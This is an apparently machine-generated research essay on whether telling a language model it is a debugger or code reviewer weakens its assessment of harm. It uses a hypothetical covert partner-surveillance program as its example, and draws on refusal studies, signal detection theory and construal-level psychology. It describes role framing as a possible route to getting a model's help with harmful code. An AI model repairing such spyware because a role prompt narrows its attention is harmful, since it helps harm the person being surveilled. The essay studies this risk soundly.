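# Whether framing a language model as debugger or reviewer suppresses its harm assessment

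## The question and what would count as an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text, including code, in response to written instructions. Companies that build products on these models usually put a standing instruction, called the system prompt, before the user's message. The system prompt often gives the model a job, such as "You are a code reviewer" or "You are an expert debugger." Instructions that tell a model who it is are called role prompts.

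A debugger finds out why a program fails and fixes it, and a code reviewer comments on how well someone else's program is made. Both jobs concern how code works, but a program can work well and still hurt people. The question is whether a model given one of these roles pays less attention to what the code is for. If it does, someone could get help with a harmful program by calling the model a debugger. A model doing legitimate work on a large codebase could also fail to mention something harmful that it would have pointed out in another setting.

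Most of the evidence on this question is indirect. Psychologists have studied how attention to means affects moral judgement in people, and software engineers have studied what human reviewers look for. AI researchers have studied role prompts, refusals and harmful coding tasks, though seldom all three together. We have to state more exactly what "suppress" means before we can tell what any of these findings would settle.

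### One program and four requests

Suppose a man has a program that runs hidden on his partner's phone and forwards the messages she receives to him, but it crashes whenever a message contains a photograph. He could ask a language model to write such a program from scratch. He could paste in his code, address the model as a debugger and ask it to fix the crash. He could address it as a reviewer and ask whether the code is tidy and the names are clear. Or he could ask what the code does.

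A task frame describes the work to be done, such as writing, fixing, reviewing or explaining, whatever role the model has. Roles and task frames usually occur together, since people ask debuggers to fix things, but either can change without the other. For example, a user can ask for the same repair with or without first writing "you are an expert debugger". An experiment that changes both at once cannot show which of them made the difference.

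Two further terms describe the model's side. Harm assessment means noticing that a request or a program may hurt someone, and judging how badly. Refusal means declining all or part of what the user wants. Refusal is an action, and it gives only indirect evidence about the assessment behind it. (Words such as "notice" and "judge" are shorthand when they apply to a model. They refer to what appears in its output or its internal computations, and imply nothing about experience.)

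Researchers mostly count refusals, because they are easy to see, but studies define refusal differently. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a sentence in which the assistant itself declines, even if the requested content follows. Warnings and silent changes of subject do not count. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) classifies replies by whether they provide the harmful material, so a safety warning that leaves it out is a refusal, and a reply that expresses concern and then provides it is compliance. If the model told the man that it could not help with covert surveillance and then gave him the corrected code anyway, the first study would record a refusal and the second would record compliance. If it said that the program looked like a tool for spying on someone and then supplied the fix, both studies would record compliance, even though the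 reply explicitly states a harm assessment.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that the debugger and reviewer roles suppress harm assessment runs as follows.

1. These roles direct attention to how code works and away from what it is for.
2. Attention of that kind weakens the noticing or the judging of harm.
3. Language models respond to role wording in the same direction.
4. The change lies in the assessment of harm, and not only in the action or in a real difference in how much harm the help does.

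The argument needs all four. Its conclusion could still be true for another reason. For instance, a model might imitate the many debugging conversations in its training data in which nobody raised a moral question, regardless of what happens to attention in people. But then the human evidence would not support the claim, and the case for it would depend entirely on experiments with models.

Real role prompts give some support to the idea that the roles direct attention to how a program works. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, includes sample prompts for both roles. The debugger prompt lists five steps, from capturing the error message to verifying that a minimal fix works. The reviewer prompt lists eight items to check, including readable code, well-chosen names, error handling and test coverage. Neither prompt mentions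 what the program is for or whom it might hurt. The reviewer prompt does mention security, but in the sense of protecting the program and its owner. A reviewer following this checklist could advise the man to keep his passwords out of the source file and make the forwarding of photographs more robust, without considering whom the program might hurt.

These samples are prompts for subagents, which are separate instances of the model that handle side tasks for the main one. A subagent receives its own prompt and some details of its environment but not Claude Code's main system prompt, so it would not receive any guidance about harmful software in that prompt. It still has what the model learned in training, and it is free to consider the code's purpose even if its checklist leaves that out.

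People limit the two jobs in similar ways. In its published account of code review, Google advises engineers to confine a bug fix to the indicated bug and its tests, and reviewers not to reopen design decisions that others have already made. Both rules keep changes small and reviews quick, but they also mean that the person reading a program isn't responsible for asking whether it should exist. This may do little damage at Google, because new projects generally go through a separate design review where somebody can ask that question. A language model that receives a program from a stranger can't rely on such an earlier review.

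However, Google's guide for reviewers, in the copy published as Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, includes a question about purpose near the top of its list. It tells reviewers to consider whether what the developer intended is good for the code's users. That question might not catch the spying program, because the man is the program's user and it serves him well. His partner is its target, and a reviewer would have to interpret "users" broadly to include her.

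The remaining premises depend on experiments. Psychologists have studied whether thinking about means dulls people's moral judgement by looking at construal level, which is how abstractly a person represents an action. Models may or may not respond as people do. The word "debugger" could lead a model to act like someone absorbed in a stack trace, but it could equally lead it to act like a professional who knows what spyware looks like. The last premise is the hardest to establish, because many things other than a weakened harm assessment can produce the same behaviour.

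### Four things that look like suppression

Suppose a model declines to write the spying program, then repairs it without comment when addressed as a debugger. Four explanations fit this behavior, though an observer might say that the role had suppressed the model's harm assessment.

The model may have failed to notice the harm. It traced the crash to the line that handles photographs and fixed that line, and nothing in its reply concerned the partner. We would expect this if the argument is right, but it is hard to test. The obvious method is to ask the model, in the same role, whether the code could hurt anyone, but asking draws its attention to the harm, which the role is supposed to prevent. A model that answers correctly when asked might still not raise the harm on its own, so spontaneous remarks are a fairer measure. They are also harder to interpret, because a model can stay silent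 for several reasons.

One of those causes is a higher threshold. The model may notice the same signs of harm in every role but need more of them before raising a concern when it is framed as a debugger or reviewer. Developers want system prompts to have some effect of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, calls for a more open answer to a question about medication if the system prompt describes a service for intensive-care teams, and a more guarded one if it warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable. It treats both needless refusal and harmful help as mistakes, and its examples of overcaution include judging a request harmful because of superficial features. Most people who want a debugger have ordinary code to debug, so a model that became somewhat slower to suspect them would be doing roughly what its developers intended,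 and the question would be whether it had gone too far.

It is also possible that the model recognised the harm and helped anyway. A reply that gives a warning and then a working fix shows this, but the recognition may not appear in the reply at all. Even a refusal need not reveal the model's assessment, since Anthropic lets Claude decline a task without giving reasons as long as it is open about not helping. It is also technically plausible that a model's harm assessment is separate from its decision to refuse, because *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

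Finally, the narrower task may really do less harm. Comments on variable names add little to the man's power over his partner. An explanation of the code could even protect her, if she found it on her phone and wants to know what it does. A model that refuses to write the program but agrees to explain it has not necessarily misjudged the harm. Repairing the program is different, because it forwards nothing if it crashes, and whoever fixes it may help the man nearly as much as the original author did.

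The rules that OpenAI published for its own models in February 2025 make a similar distinction, as summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. One rule requires the model to comply when users ask it to transform restricted or sensitive material, including hazardous information and personal data. Another prohibits it from facilitating illicit behaviour. Renaming the variables in the spying program fits fairly easily under the first rule. Repairing the program is closer to facilitation, because it gives the man something he did not have before. So a model that follows its rules correctly could treat fixing, reviewing and writing differently, and a researcher who compared only refusal rates across those tasks might mistake this for a failure to recognise harm. To avoid this, the researcher can keep the same request to fix the same crash and change only the role.

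### Two kinds of reviewer

A debugger has a fairly clear role, which is to get the program running. Nobody expects a debugger to judge whether the program should run. "Reviewer" is more ambiguous, because it covers both people who help an author improve code and people whose job is to keep bad code out.

People have long reviewed code to improve it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied the practice at Google through 12 interviews, a survey and the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes. One of the company's first employees told the researchers that Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit. The study is also relevant to the other meaning of review, as gatekeeping. In his notes on the study, also titled *Modern code review*, Reid lists gatekeeping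 and accident prevention among the purposes that matter more than finding bugs.

Google separates checking code from deciding whether to let it in. A change needs a peer to confirm that the code is correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the codebase to agree to let it in, and someone qualified to approve its style, although one person often does all three. Google calls the owners gatekeepers. More generally, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), reviewers end by accepting a change, rejecting it or waiting for another version.

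The spread of AI-written code seems to have made some reviewers stricter about what they require before reviewing a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers which review practices they had adopted or dropped as AI-written changes became common, and 119 of them (59.5%) described checks on where a change came from and why. Before the review began, they wanted a human rationale, disclosure of AI use, or a person who would answer for the code. A reviewer who asks for the reason behind a change before reading it is attending to what the code is for. If the reviewer's role is understood this way, it directs attention toward the code's purpose, contrary to the first premise of the argument.

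So the reviewer frame could make a model flag harmful programs less often or more often. A model that treats review as improving code would comment on structure and naming and might not assess the program's purpose. A model that treats review as gatekeeping would look for something wrong and would probably flag more programs of every sort, including harmless ones. An experiment that averaged over both might report no effect because the two had cancelled out. A gatekeeper may also be checking for something other than harm to the public. Code owners at Google ask whether the code will be easy to maintain and whether their team has the expertise to maintain it, and well-written spyware could satisfy them on both points.

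Anthropic's sample reviewer is clearly the kind meant to improve a change. It sorts its feedback into things the author must fix, things the author should fix and things to consider, and has no option to reject the change outright. Unlike the sample debugger, it also has no tools for editing files. A researcher can count a withheld fix as a sign of a debugger's harm assessment, but a reviewer that only writes comments has little to withhold, so the natural sign to count is a comment about harm.

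### Sensitivity and criterion

If a model flags fewer programs in the debugger role, it may have become worse at telling harmful programs from harmless ones, or it may only have become less likely to flag any program, harmful or not. The flagging rate alone doesn't show which, but psychologists use signal detection theory to distinguish the two.

The theory assumes that each program gives the judge some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful programs give more on average, but some harmless programs give more than some harmful ones. The judge flags a program when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines sensitivity (d′) as the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread, and the criterion (c) as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher c means the judge needs more evidence to flag a program.

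Both numbers come from two rates that a researcher can count. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful programs that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless ones. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 20% becomes −0.84.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires harmless programs. The best comparison for a harmful program is a harmless twin, which matches it in everything except purpose. For the spying program, the twin could forward a person's own messages to their own tablet and have the same bug in how it handles photographs.

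In an invented example, a model without a role is given 200 spying programs and 200 twins, and flags 180 of the spying programs and 40 of the twins. Its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate 20%, so d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and c is −½ (1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. When the same model is given the role of debugger, it flags only 140 of the spying programs. How to interpret that drop depends on how many of the twins it flags in that role.

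| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Debugger, higher threshold | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| Debugger, lower sensitivity | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Debugger that sometimes skips the question | 70% | 15.6% | 1.54 | 0.24 |

If the debugger flags only 11 twins, or 5.5%, it distinguishes the two groups as well as before but flags a program only on stronger evidence. If it still flags 40, its sensitivity has dropped to 1.37, and it has become worse at telling a spying program from a harmless one. The two cases are equally bad for the people whose messages these programs forward, since 40 more programs get through in each. But they mean very different things for the claim about harm assessment, and they need different remedies. An instruction to flag programs on weaker evidence could fix the first case, but in the second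 it would catch more harmful programs only by raising the number of false alarms above 40.

In the lower-sensitivity case, c also rises, from −0.22 to 0.16, even though the model flags as many harmless programs as before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the groups, and that midpoint shifts when the groups move closer together. A rise in c is therefore poor evidence of growing reluctance to flag programs unless d′ is unchanged.

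The last row is perhaps the most realistic picture of harm that goes unnoticed. Here the debugger role stops the model from considering the purpose of two programs in nine, harmful or not, and the model judges the rest as before. Hits and false alarms both fall by two ninths, which lowers sensitivity and raises the criterion. A mixture of these two changes is therefore consistent with the claim, but a sensitivity that does not fall at all would count against it.

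The method needs a fair number of programs. If each program counts as an independent judgement, the fall from 2.12 to 1.37 has a standard error of about 0.21 with 200 programs of each kind, so the fall is clear. With 15 of each kind, the standard error is about 0.76, as large as the fall. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% also need adjusting, because they make z infinite. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a common adjustment, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests.

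Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this arithmetic to refusals in 13 models. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt across eight kinds of instruction. One kind told the model to answer directly where possible, another to refuse whatever might enable harm, and another to treat harmful text as data for analysis, which is close to what a reviewer does. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm. The criterion was 0.30 under the instructions to refuse and 0.55 under the instructions to answer, and it was higher under the instructions to answer in every model. Sensitivity changed much less, and the direction of the change varied from model to model. It was highest, at 2.46, under the instructions to answer, so a push towards helpfulness did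 not make safe and unsafe requests harder to tell apart.

None of those instructions gave the model a profession, and the material consisted of requests rather than programs to repair. The three proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were also tested on only 28 to 30 requests each because of cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that refusals do not directly measure whether a model recognises harm, and their calculation counts a clarifying question the same as full compliance. Still, the result makes it a reasonable first expectation that the debugger and reviewer roles will move the threshold more than the sensitivity.

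A finding from an unrelated task points the same way and suggests a mechanism. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to recognise AI-written texts after being told what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and sensitivity by only 0.14, the latter in no consistent direction. Role prompts may similarly imply how common harmful code is. Debuggers mostly see ordinary programs with ordinary faults, while gatekeepers are needed because some of what arrives should be kept out. If models draw that inference, the debugger role would raise the threshold for flagging harm and a gatekeeping reviewer role would lower it, without changing how well the model understands the code's effects on people.

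The formulas do not specify what a flag is, and the meaning of d′ depends on that choice. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) uses the same equations to measure how well models predict their own refusals, so a high d′ there does not show that they can recognise harm. When the flag is a refusal, d′ measures how well a model's actions separate the harmful from the harmless, and a model that detects the harm but helps anyway will score as badly as one that fails to detect it. A test of the claim about assessment therefore has to use a judgement about harm as the flag, recorded separately from the decision to help. The claim would be supported if d′ for those judgements fell when only the role changed and the programs and task stayed the same.

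## Whether thinking about means weakens moral judgement in people

The second premise of the argument is that paying attention to how something works makes one less likely to notice harm or judge it severely. If that is true of people, a programmer who has spent an hour tracing a crash in spyware should object to it less readily than a colleague who has just heard what the program is for. Psychologists have studied a more general version of this question by leading people to think about the means or the purpose of an action, or about near or distant events, and then asking them for moral judgements. People who have been thinking about means judge more harshly, if anything. The evidence on people's own conduct is more favourable to the premise, but there is less of it and it has other problems.

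### Describing an action by its steps or by its purpose

Most actions have more than one correct description. Someone locking a door is both putting a key in a lock and securing the house. The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner based their theory of action identification on this in the 1980s. A low-level description covers how a person performs an action, and a high-level one covers why. According to the theory, people prefer high-level descriptions while an action is going well, and turn to its mechanics when it becomes difficult or fails. A debugger starts work when something has failed, so we expect the job to draw attention to mechanics even without an instruction to focus on them.

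Vallacher and Wegner measured people's preferences with a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form. For each of 25 activities, people choose between a low-level and a high-level description. For voting, the choice is between marking a ballot and influencing an election. The score is the number of high-level descriptions chosen. Most of the activities are ordinary, such as brushing teeth or paying the rent, so the form measures how people describe actions but not whether they see harm in them.

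Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman extended the idea from actions to objects and events in construal-level theory. Their main addition was the claim that people represent something more abstractly the more distant it seems in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

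The theory also makes a prediction about moral judgement. Moral principles are high-level because they are general and hold across many situations. Someone who thinks of an act abstractly should therefore judge it mainly by the principle it breaks or upholds, while someone who thinks of it concretely should give the principle less weight and the circumstances more. The spying program shows what this could mean for a debugger. At a low level, the job is to stop the program crashing when a message contains a photograph, while at a high level it is to help a man read his partner's messages. Only the high-level description includes the partner, so a debugger who thinks only about the crash has no reason to consider her.

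This reasoning combines two claims, that concrete thinking leaves out the purpose of an act and that it gives the circumstances more weight. These claims can predict different judgements. Most of the moral experiments used stories whose circumstances excuse the actor, so both claims predict milder judgements there. In a harmful program, the circumstances often count against the actor. For example, the man's program runs hidden, which is a detail of how it works and also the best evidence that his partner has not agreed to it.

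### Experiments with opposite results

Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, tested the prediction in Israel by varying distance. They borrowed stories about acts that break a common moral rule but apparently harm nobody. In one, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans with it. In another, a brother and sister have sex once, using two kinds of contraception, and decide not to do it again. Participants who imagined these events happening next year judged them more harshly than those who imagined them happening tomorrow. Participants were also harsher when they adopted another person's thoughts and feelings instead of their own. Good deeds also seemed more virtuous at a distance, even when the circumstances made them less impressive, as when a fashion company's donation to the poor increased its sales.

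Another study in the series bears more directly on the idea that focusing on steps hides an act's purpose, because its participants chose how to describe the acts. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* describes one such choice, between desecrating a national symbol and cutting a flag into rags. Participants preferred the moral description when the act lay further in the future. If the theory explains this correctly, imagining the act next year rather than tomorrow made them think of it more as a violation than as cutting cloth.

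Distance changes how people think about an act only indirectly. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, used a more direct method, the how/why manipulation, which other researchers had developed for different purposes. It starts from an ordinary goal, here improving and maintaining one's health. Half of the participants write down how they could do that, then how they could carry out their own answer, and so on until they have given four answers. Someone who starts with eating healthy food, for example, must then say how to do so. The other half give a reason for looking after their health, then a reason for that reason, and so on for the same number of answers. The experimenters present the moral judgements that follow as a separate study. The exercise has nothing to do with the stories being judged, so it can affect the judgements only if the way of thinking carries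 over.

Gong and Medin tried to extend the Israeli result and found the reverse. In their Study 1, 34 students at Northwestern University in the United States rated the flag and incest stories, plus one about a man who eats his dead dog and another about a student who cheats in an exam. The scale ran from −5 to 5, and the researchers reversed it so that higher numbers meant greater condemnation. Thinking about means made the students more severe, with the "how" group averaging 3.67 and the "why" group 2.55.

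Their Study 2 is the most relevant to harm, because one of its stories has a victim. A student abandons a friend who is in great danger of alcohol poisoning. The "how" group again judged more harshly. When the 46 participants retold the stories from memory, the "why" group used more abstract language, which is some evidence that the exercise changed how they represented the events. In Study 3, the "how" group rated good deeds as more moral. Study 4 replaced the exercise with a word task. Starting from words such as dogs, birds and fish, participants named either increasingly specific examples or increasingly broad categories. Those who named examples condemned the taboo acts more strongly.

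Finally, Gong and Medin repeated one of the Israeli studies with its original materials and 36 American students. They reported that the students judged events set tomorrow more harshly than events set next year, again the reverse of the original result. The printed averages show the opposite, apparently because of an error. The psychologists who later pooled the data from both countries also describe the American result as a reversal.

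Those psychologists, Žeželj and Jokić, repeated three of the Israeli studies and Gong and Medin's Study 1 in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014). They worked in Belgrade with materials from both teams and a preregistered plan. They found no systematic effect of temporal distance. In the pooled data from 210 people in three countries, judgements of the taboo acts averaged −2.76 for next year and −2.89 for tomorrow, on a scale where −5 was the most severe.

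Social distance did have an effect. The 105 Serbian students judged acts more harshly from the viewpoint of someone they knew than from their own (3.91 versus 3.47 on a five-point scale). This agrees with construal-level theory, but a simpler explanation is that the students may have believed the people they had in mind were stricter than themselves.

The how/why manipulation again made the "how" group harsher. Among 163 people from Serbia, Israel and the United States, the pooled difference between the groups' averages was g = −0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11), where the minus sign means that the "how" group gave lower, more condemning ratings. The averages and spreads in the same paper imply a somewhat larger difference, about 0.46. The pooled difference is much smaller than the one in Gong and Medin's original study, which was about one standard deviation,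 and it includes their 34 students. It is still in the opposite direction from the one assumed in the second premise.

### Why "how" might lead to harsher judgement

Gong and Medin suggest that concrete descriptions have more emotional force because they are easier to picture. They cite an analysis of the Nuremberg trials, where prosecutors relied heavily on concrete descriptions of what the defendants had done. They also suggest that their students may have treated the mitigating details as poor excuses. In that case, paying more attention to the contraceptives in the incest story would not make students judge the siblings less harshly.

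The original team, Eyal, Liberman and Trope, proposed a different explanation in *Thinking of Why a Transgression Occurred May Draw Attention to Extenuating Circumstances* (2014). They argue that asking "why" about a moral story unintentionally brings excuses to mind, although in other settings it directs people to general principles. Asked why the siblings did it, people are more likely to say that the siblings loved each other or had made sure they were alone than that they were sinful.

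They tested this with 83 students. One group considered how the person in each story had performed the act, another considered why, and a control group received no such instruction. The students then rated the acts and reported, on a scale from 1 to 4, how much they had thought about the violated principle, the circumstances and the specific actions. The "why" group reported thinking more about the circumstances than the "how" group did (2.82 vs. 2.32) and somewhat less about the principle (3.38 vs. 3.61). Both results fit the explanation.

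The control group makes this explanation less convincing. If excuses accounted for the difference, the "why" group should have been milder than people who had no instruction. But the two groups scored nearly the same, at −2.67 and −2.81, while the "how" group scored −3.54. This pattern suggests that thinking about "how" made judgements harsher. However, each group had only 24 to 31 people, neither instruction clearly differed from the control, and even the difference between "how" and "why" fell short of the usual standard for significance (p = .079).

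This experiment is closer to a debugger's situation than the others are. Participants considered the mechanics of the act they were judging, as a debugger considers the mechanics of a program whose purpose is in question, rather than carrying over a habit from an exercise about health. If thinking about steps makes people think less about the moral principle, the "how" group should have reported thinking less about the violated principle than the control group did, but the two groups' reports were almost identical (3.61 and 3.63). This result calls for caution because the "how" group also reported thinking slightly less about the specific actions than the other groups did, so the instruction may not have directed their attention where the researchers intended.

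Žeželj and Jokić replied with an experiment on 107 students who judged good deeds. The "why" group found the deeds less virtuous, though the difference was again marginal (p = .089). In *A Rejoinder to Comments*, they suggest that a "why" question about morality may lead people to look for the cause of an act rather than its goal. "Why" is ambiguous in programming too. Someone debugging asks why the program crashes, and the answer is a cause somewhere in the code. Researchers who want a model to consider purpose would therefore have to ask what the program is for, since "why" could lead it to look for the cause of the crash instead.

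The table shows moral judgements by people who had been thinking concretely or abstractly. Higher numbers mean stronger condemnation of bad acts or stronger approval of good ones. The scales differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

| Experiment | People | Acts judged | "How" | "Why" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Medin, Study 1 | 34 | Taboo acts, cheating | 3.67 | 2.55 |
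| Gong and Medin, Study 2 | 46 | Misconduct among students | 4.52 | 4.17 |
| Gong and Medin, Study 3 | 32 | Good deeds | 4.75 | 4.03 |
| Gong and Medin, Study 4 (word task) | 42 | Taboo acts, cheating | 3.45 | 2.64 |
| Žeželj and Jokić, Serbian sample | 48 | Taboo acts, cheating | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| Eyal and colleagues, reply | 83, including controls | Taboo acts | 3.54 | 2.67 |
| Žeželj and Jokić, rejoinder | 107, including controls | Good deeds | 4.87 | 4.47 |

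In every row, people rated bad acts as worse and good acts as better when they thought concretely. We would expect this if concrete thinking made them more sensitive to the difference between good and bad acts. If it had only shifted their criterion, making them readier to disapprove, they should have rated good acts lower too. However, none of these experiments had the same people judge matched good and bad acts, and a general tendency to use the ends of the scale would produce the same pattern.

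### Attempts to reconcile the findings

The wider literature looks more favourable to the theory. Mårtensson (2017), in *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments*, reviewed 24 articles. In 13, abstract or distant thinking went with stronger moral judgement or better moral behaviour, and in two, concrete or near thinking did. But most of the 13 varied distance rather than directly changing how people thought, and counting articles gives small studies as much weight as large ones.

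One of the two contrary articles, a 2012 study of hypocrisy by the psychologist Joris Lammers, may not be contrary evidence. Gong and Medin first cited it as evidence that abstract thinking makes people milder towards others. But two years later, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, they wrote that distance had made people in the study harsher towards others and milder towards themselves.

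The type of moral concern may also matter. In *The Influence of Temporal and Spatial Distance on Moral Judgment*, placing events further in the future increased the weight people gave to justice and reduced the weight they gave to care, but only among women. By contrast, in one experiment in Mårtensson's review, abstract thinking made people value fairness and protection from harm more, and loyalty, authority and purity less. The two findings conflict on whether abstraction strengthens or weakens concern for a person who gets hurt. The taboo stories can't settle this because they were deliberately written so that nobody gets hurt.

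*Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political Attitudes* proposes three reasons for the conflicting results. People differ in their core values, so thinking about principles does not lead everyone to the same verdict. Abstract thinking may affect reasoning about consequences and reasoning about rules differently. The methods used to make people think abstractly may also have different effects. These explanations are sensible, but they allow the effect to change direction in so many ways that the theory offers little help in predicting what a debugger or a reviewer would do.

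The best support for the idea that thinking about the steps of an action hides its purpose comes from research on intention. *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent* distinguishes proximal from distal intent, using a killing as an example. Proximal intent means that the killer delivered the blow with awareness and control, while distal intent means that the killer had the malevolent goal in mind at that moment. People who read that the killing happened 75 years ago put more emphasis on the goal than people who read that it happened two weeks ago.

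*Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions* reports a similar comparison. Participants rated how responsible an actor named Alex was for what happened. When Alex was distant, the average rating was 5.70 if Alex had the further goal and 3.87 if not. When Alex was near, the averages were 5.02 and 4.19. The goal therefore raised ratings by 1.83 points at a distance but only 0.83 points close up, although the two groups were equally harsh overall. This is the kind of change the second premise describes, in which people close to the act still consider purpose but give it less weight. An experiment that recorded only average harshness would have missed it. However, the researchers varied distance, and more recent work has cast doubt on whether distance changes how abstractly people think.

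### Whether distance changes construal at all

Researchers who explain an effect of distance by construal level assume that distance makes people think more abstractly and that abstract thinking changes their moral judgement. Calderon and colleagues tested the first assumption on a far larger scale than earlier work, and the final version of their study appeared in April 2026. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people. Each person imagined a set of activities as close or distant in one of four ways, then filled in the Behavior Identification Form or a shortened version of it.

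The table below gives the results as d, the difference between the groups in standard deviations (unrelated to the d′ of signal detection). Positive values are consistent with the theory. As a check, other participants rated how distant each situation felt, and the "Felt distance" column gives the difference in their ratings.

| Distance | Close and distant versions | Felt distance | Effect on the form | Original study |
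|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Space | A new home nearby; one in a distant city | 1.22 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Social | Someone similar; someone dissimilar | 1.58 | −0.27 | No direct original |
| Likelihood | A 95% chance of an event; a 5% chance | 1.98 | 0.03 | No direct original |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year chose, on average, about a third of a point more abstract descriptions on a 19-item scale. An experiment would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. The original experiment had 32, and earlier experiments on distance and abstraction had a median of 70.

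The social result went against the theory because of a flaw in the questionnaire, whose abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer than its concrete ones. For example, securing the house sounds more worthwhile than putting a key in a lock. Participants described people like themselves in more flattering terms, which raised the abstraction scores. When the researchers adjusted for how pleasant each description sounded, the social effect fell to 0.006. The adjustment left the effects of space and likelihood close to zero and raised the effect of time slightly, to 0.12.

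In a reply, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, defenders of the theory object that many participants were inattentive or took part in a non-native language, and that some translations lost the intended meaning. They also call the distance manipulations confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant things sounded. They reanalysed some of the project's data and ran a new replication, and both showed an effect of temporal distance.

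Some of these objections are stronger than others. About 17% of participants failed a question about what they had just imagined, which is a lot, but excluding them did not make the effects appear, and the estimate for time stayed at 0.08. If poor translation had hidden a large effect, we would expect the effect to show up in some languages and not in others, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign that results varied by language or country. The complaint about the checks is fairer, because the people who rated how distant a situation felt had not taken part in that version of the study. For time, at least, both sides have found an effect in the predicted direction, so they disagree mainly about its size and whether the project measured it well.

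An independent project suggests that the problem extends beyond one questionnaire. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) describes replications of 20 randomly sampled published studies, with 6,513 participants in all, 2.5 times as many as in the originals. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation below .10. Because the studies were sampled at random, a few badly chosen experiments are unlikely to explain this result. It lowers confidence in the theory as a whole but does not show which of the two links fails most often.

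These failures matter less for the debugger and reviewer roles than they might seem to, because telling a model that it is a debugger doesn't place the program nearer in time or space. It is more like a direct instruction to think about means, especially when it comes with a list of steps, as Anthropic's sample prompt does. Such instructions do change people's answers on the form. In the tests that Calderon and colleagues ran beforehand, asking people to imagine events in more abstract or more concrete terms produced a difference of d = 1.42, more than 17 times the effect of temporal distance. Part of this difference may be compliance, since people just told to think concretely will naturally pick the concrete description. Even so, the multilab study doesn't prove that a role cannot make people think in terms of steps.

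The multilab study does undermine much of the evidence that thinking in steps makes moral judgement milder, because that evidence came largely from studies of distance. If distance hardly affects how abstractly people think, the harsher judgements of distant acts in the Israeli experiments either had another cause or were chance findings. The same doubt applies to the research on Alex's intentions, which did not establish that the distant group was thinking more abstractly.

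The how/why experiments are therefore the best evidence on the second link, and they point against the premise. They are small, and the audit suggests that some would not replicate with larger samples. A reasonable reading is that concrete thinking either makes people judge a stranger's misconduct slightly more harshly or has no effect. Nothing suggests that it makes their judgements much milder. The experiments also don't test other effects a role prompt might have, such as giving the model an occupational identity or making its own output more concrete.

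### Judging strangers and doing one's own work

The results differ when researchers study people's own behaviour. *Construing Morality at High versus Low Levels Induces Better Self-control* (2017) describes two experiments with students in Taiwan. In the first, 102 students completed an exercise about acting morally. The "why" group gave reasons, such as building a better tomorrow, and the "how" group gave methods, such as reminding themselves of role models. An experimenter then said she needed help coding data sheets, which would take about five minutes each. The "why" group volunteered for 7.12 sheets on average and the "how" group for 5.24. In the second experiment, with 90 students, the "why" group was less selfish when dividing money with a stranger and more likely to return a coin that the experimenter had given them by mistake.

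Thinking about means went with worse behaviour, but this may not support the premise, because the exercise was about morality itself and the "why" group had just spent several minutes listing reasons to be good. An exercise about health, like the one Gong and Medin used, would have better tested whether abstract thinking alone improves conduct.

The researchers' explanation also fits a debugger poorly. They attribute the difference to self-control, which they measured by how much people slowed down when naming the colour of a word that spelled a different colour. The "why" group slowed by 97 milliseconds and the "how" group by 139. Self-control helps people resist a temptation they already recognise as wrong, such as keeping the coin, but it would not help a programmer who has not realised that the program is spyware. In terms of the four premises, the result is evidence about action and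 only weak evidence about the assessment of harm.

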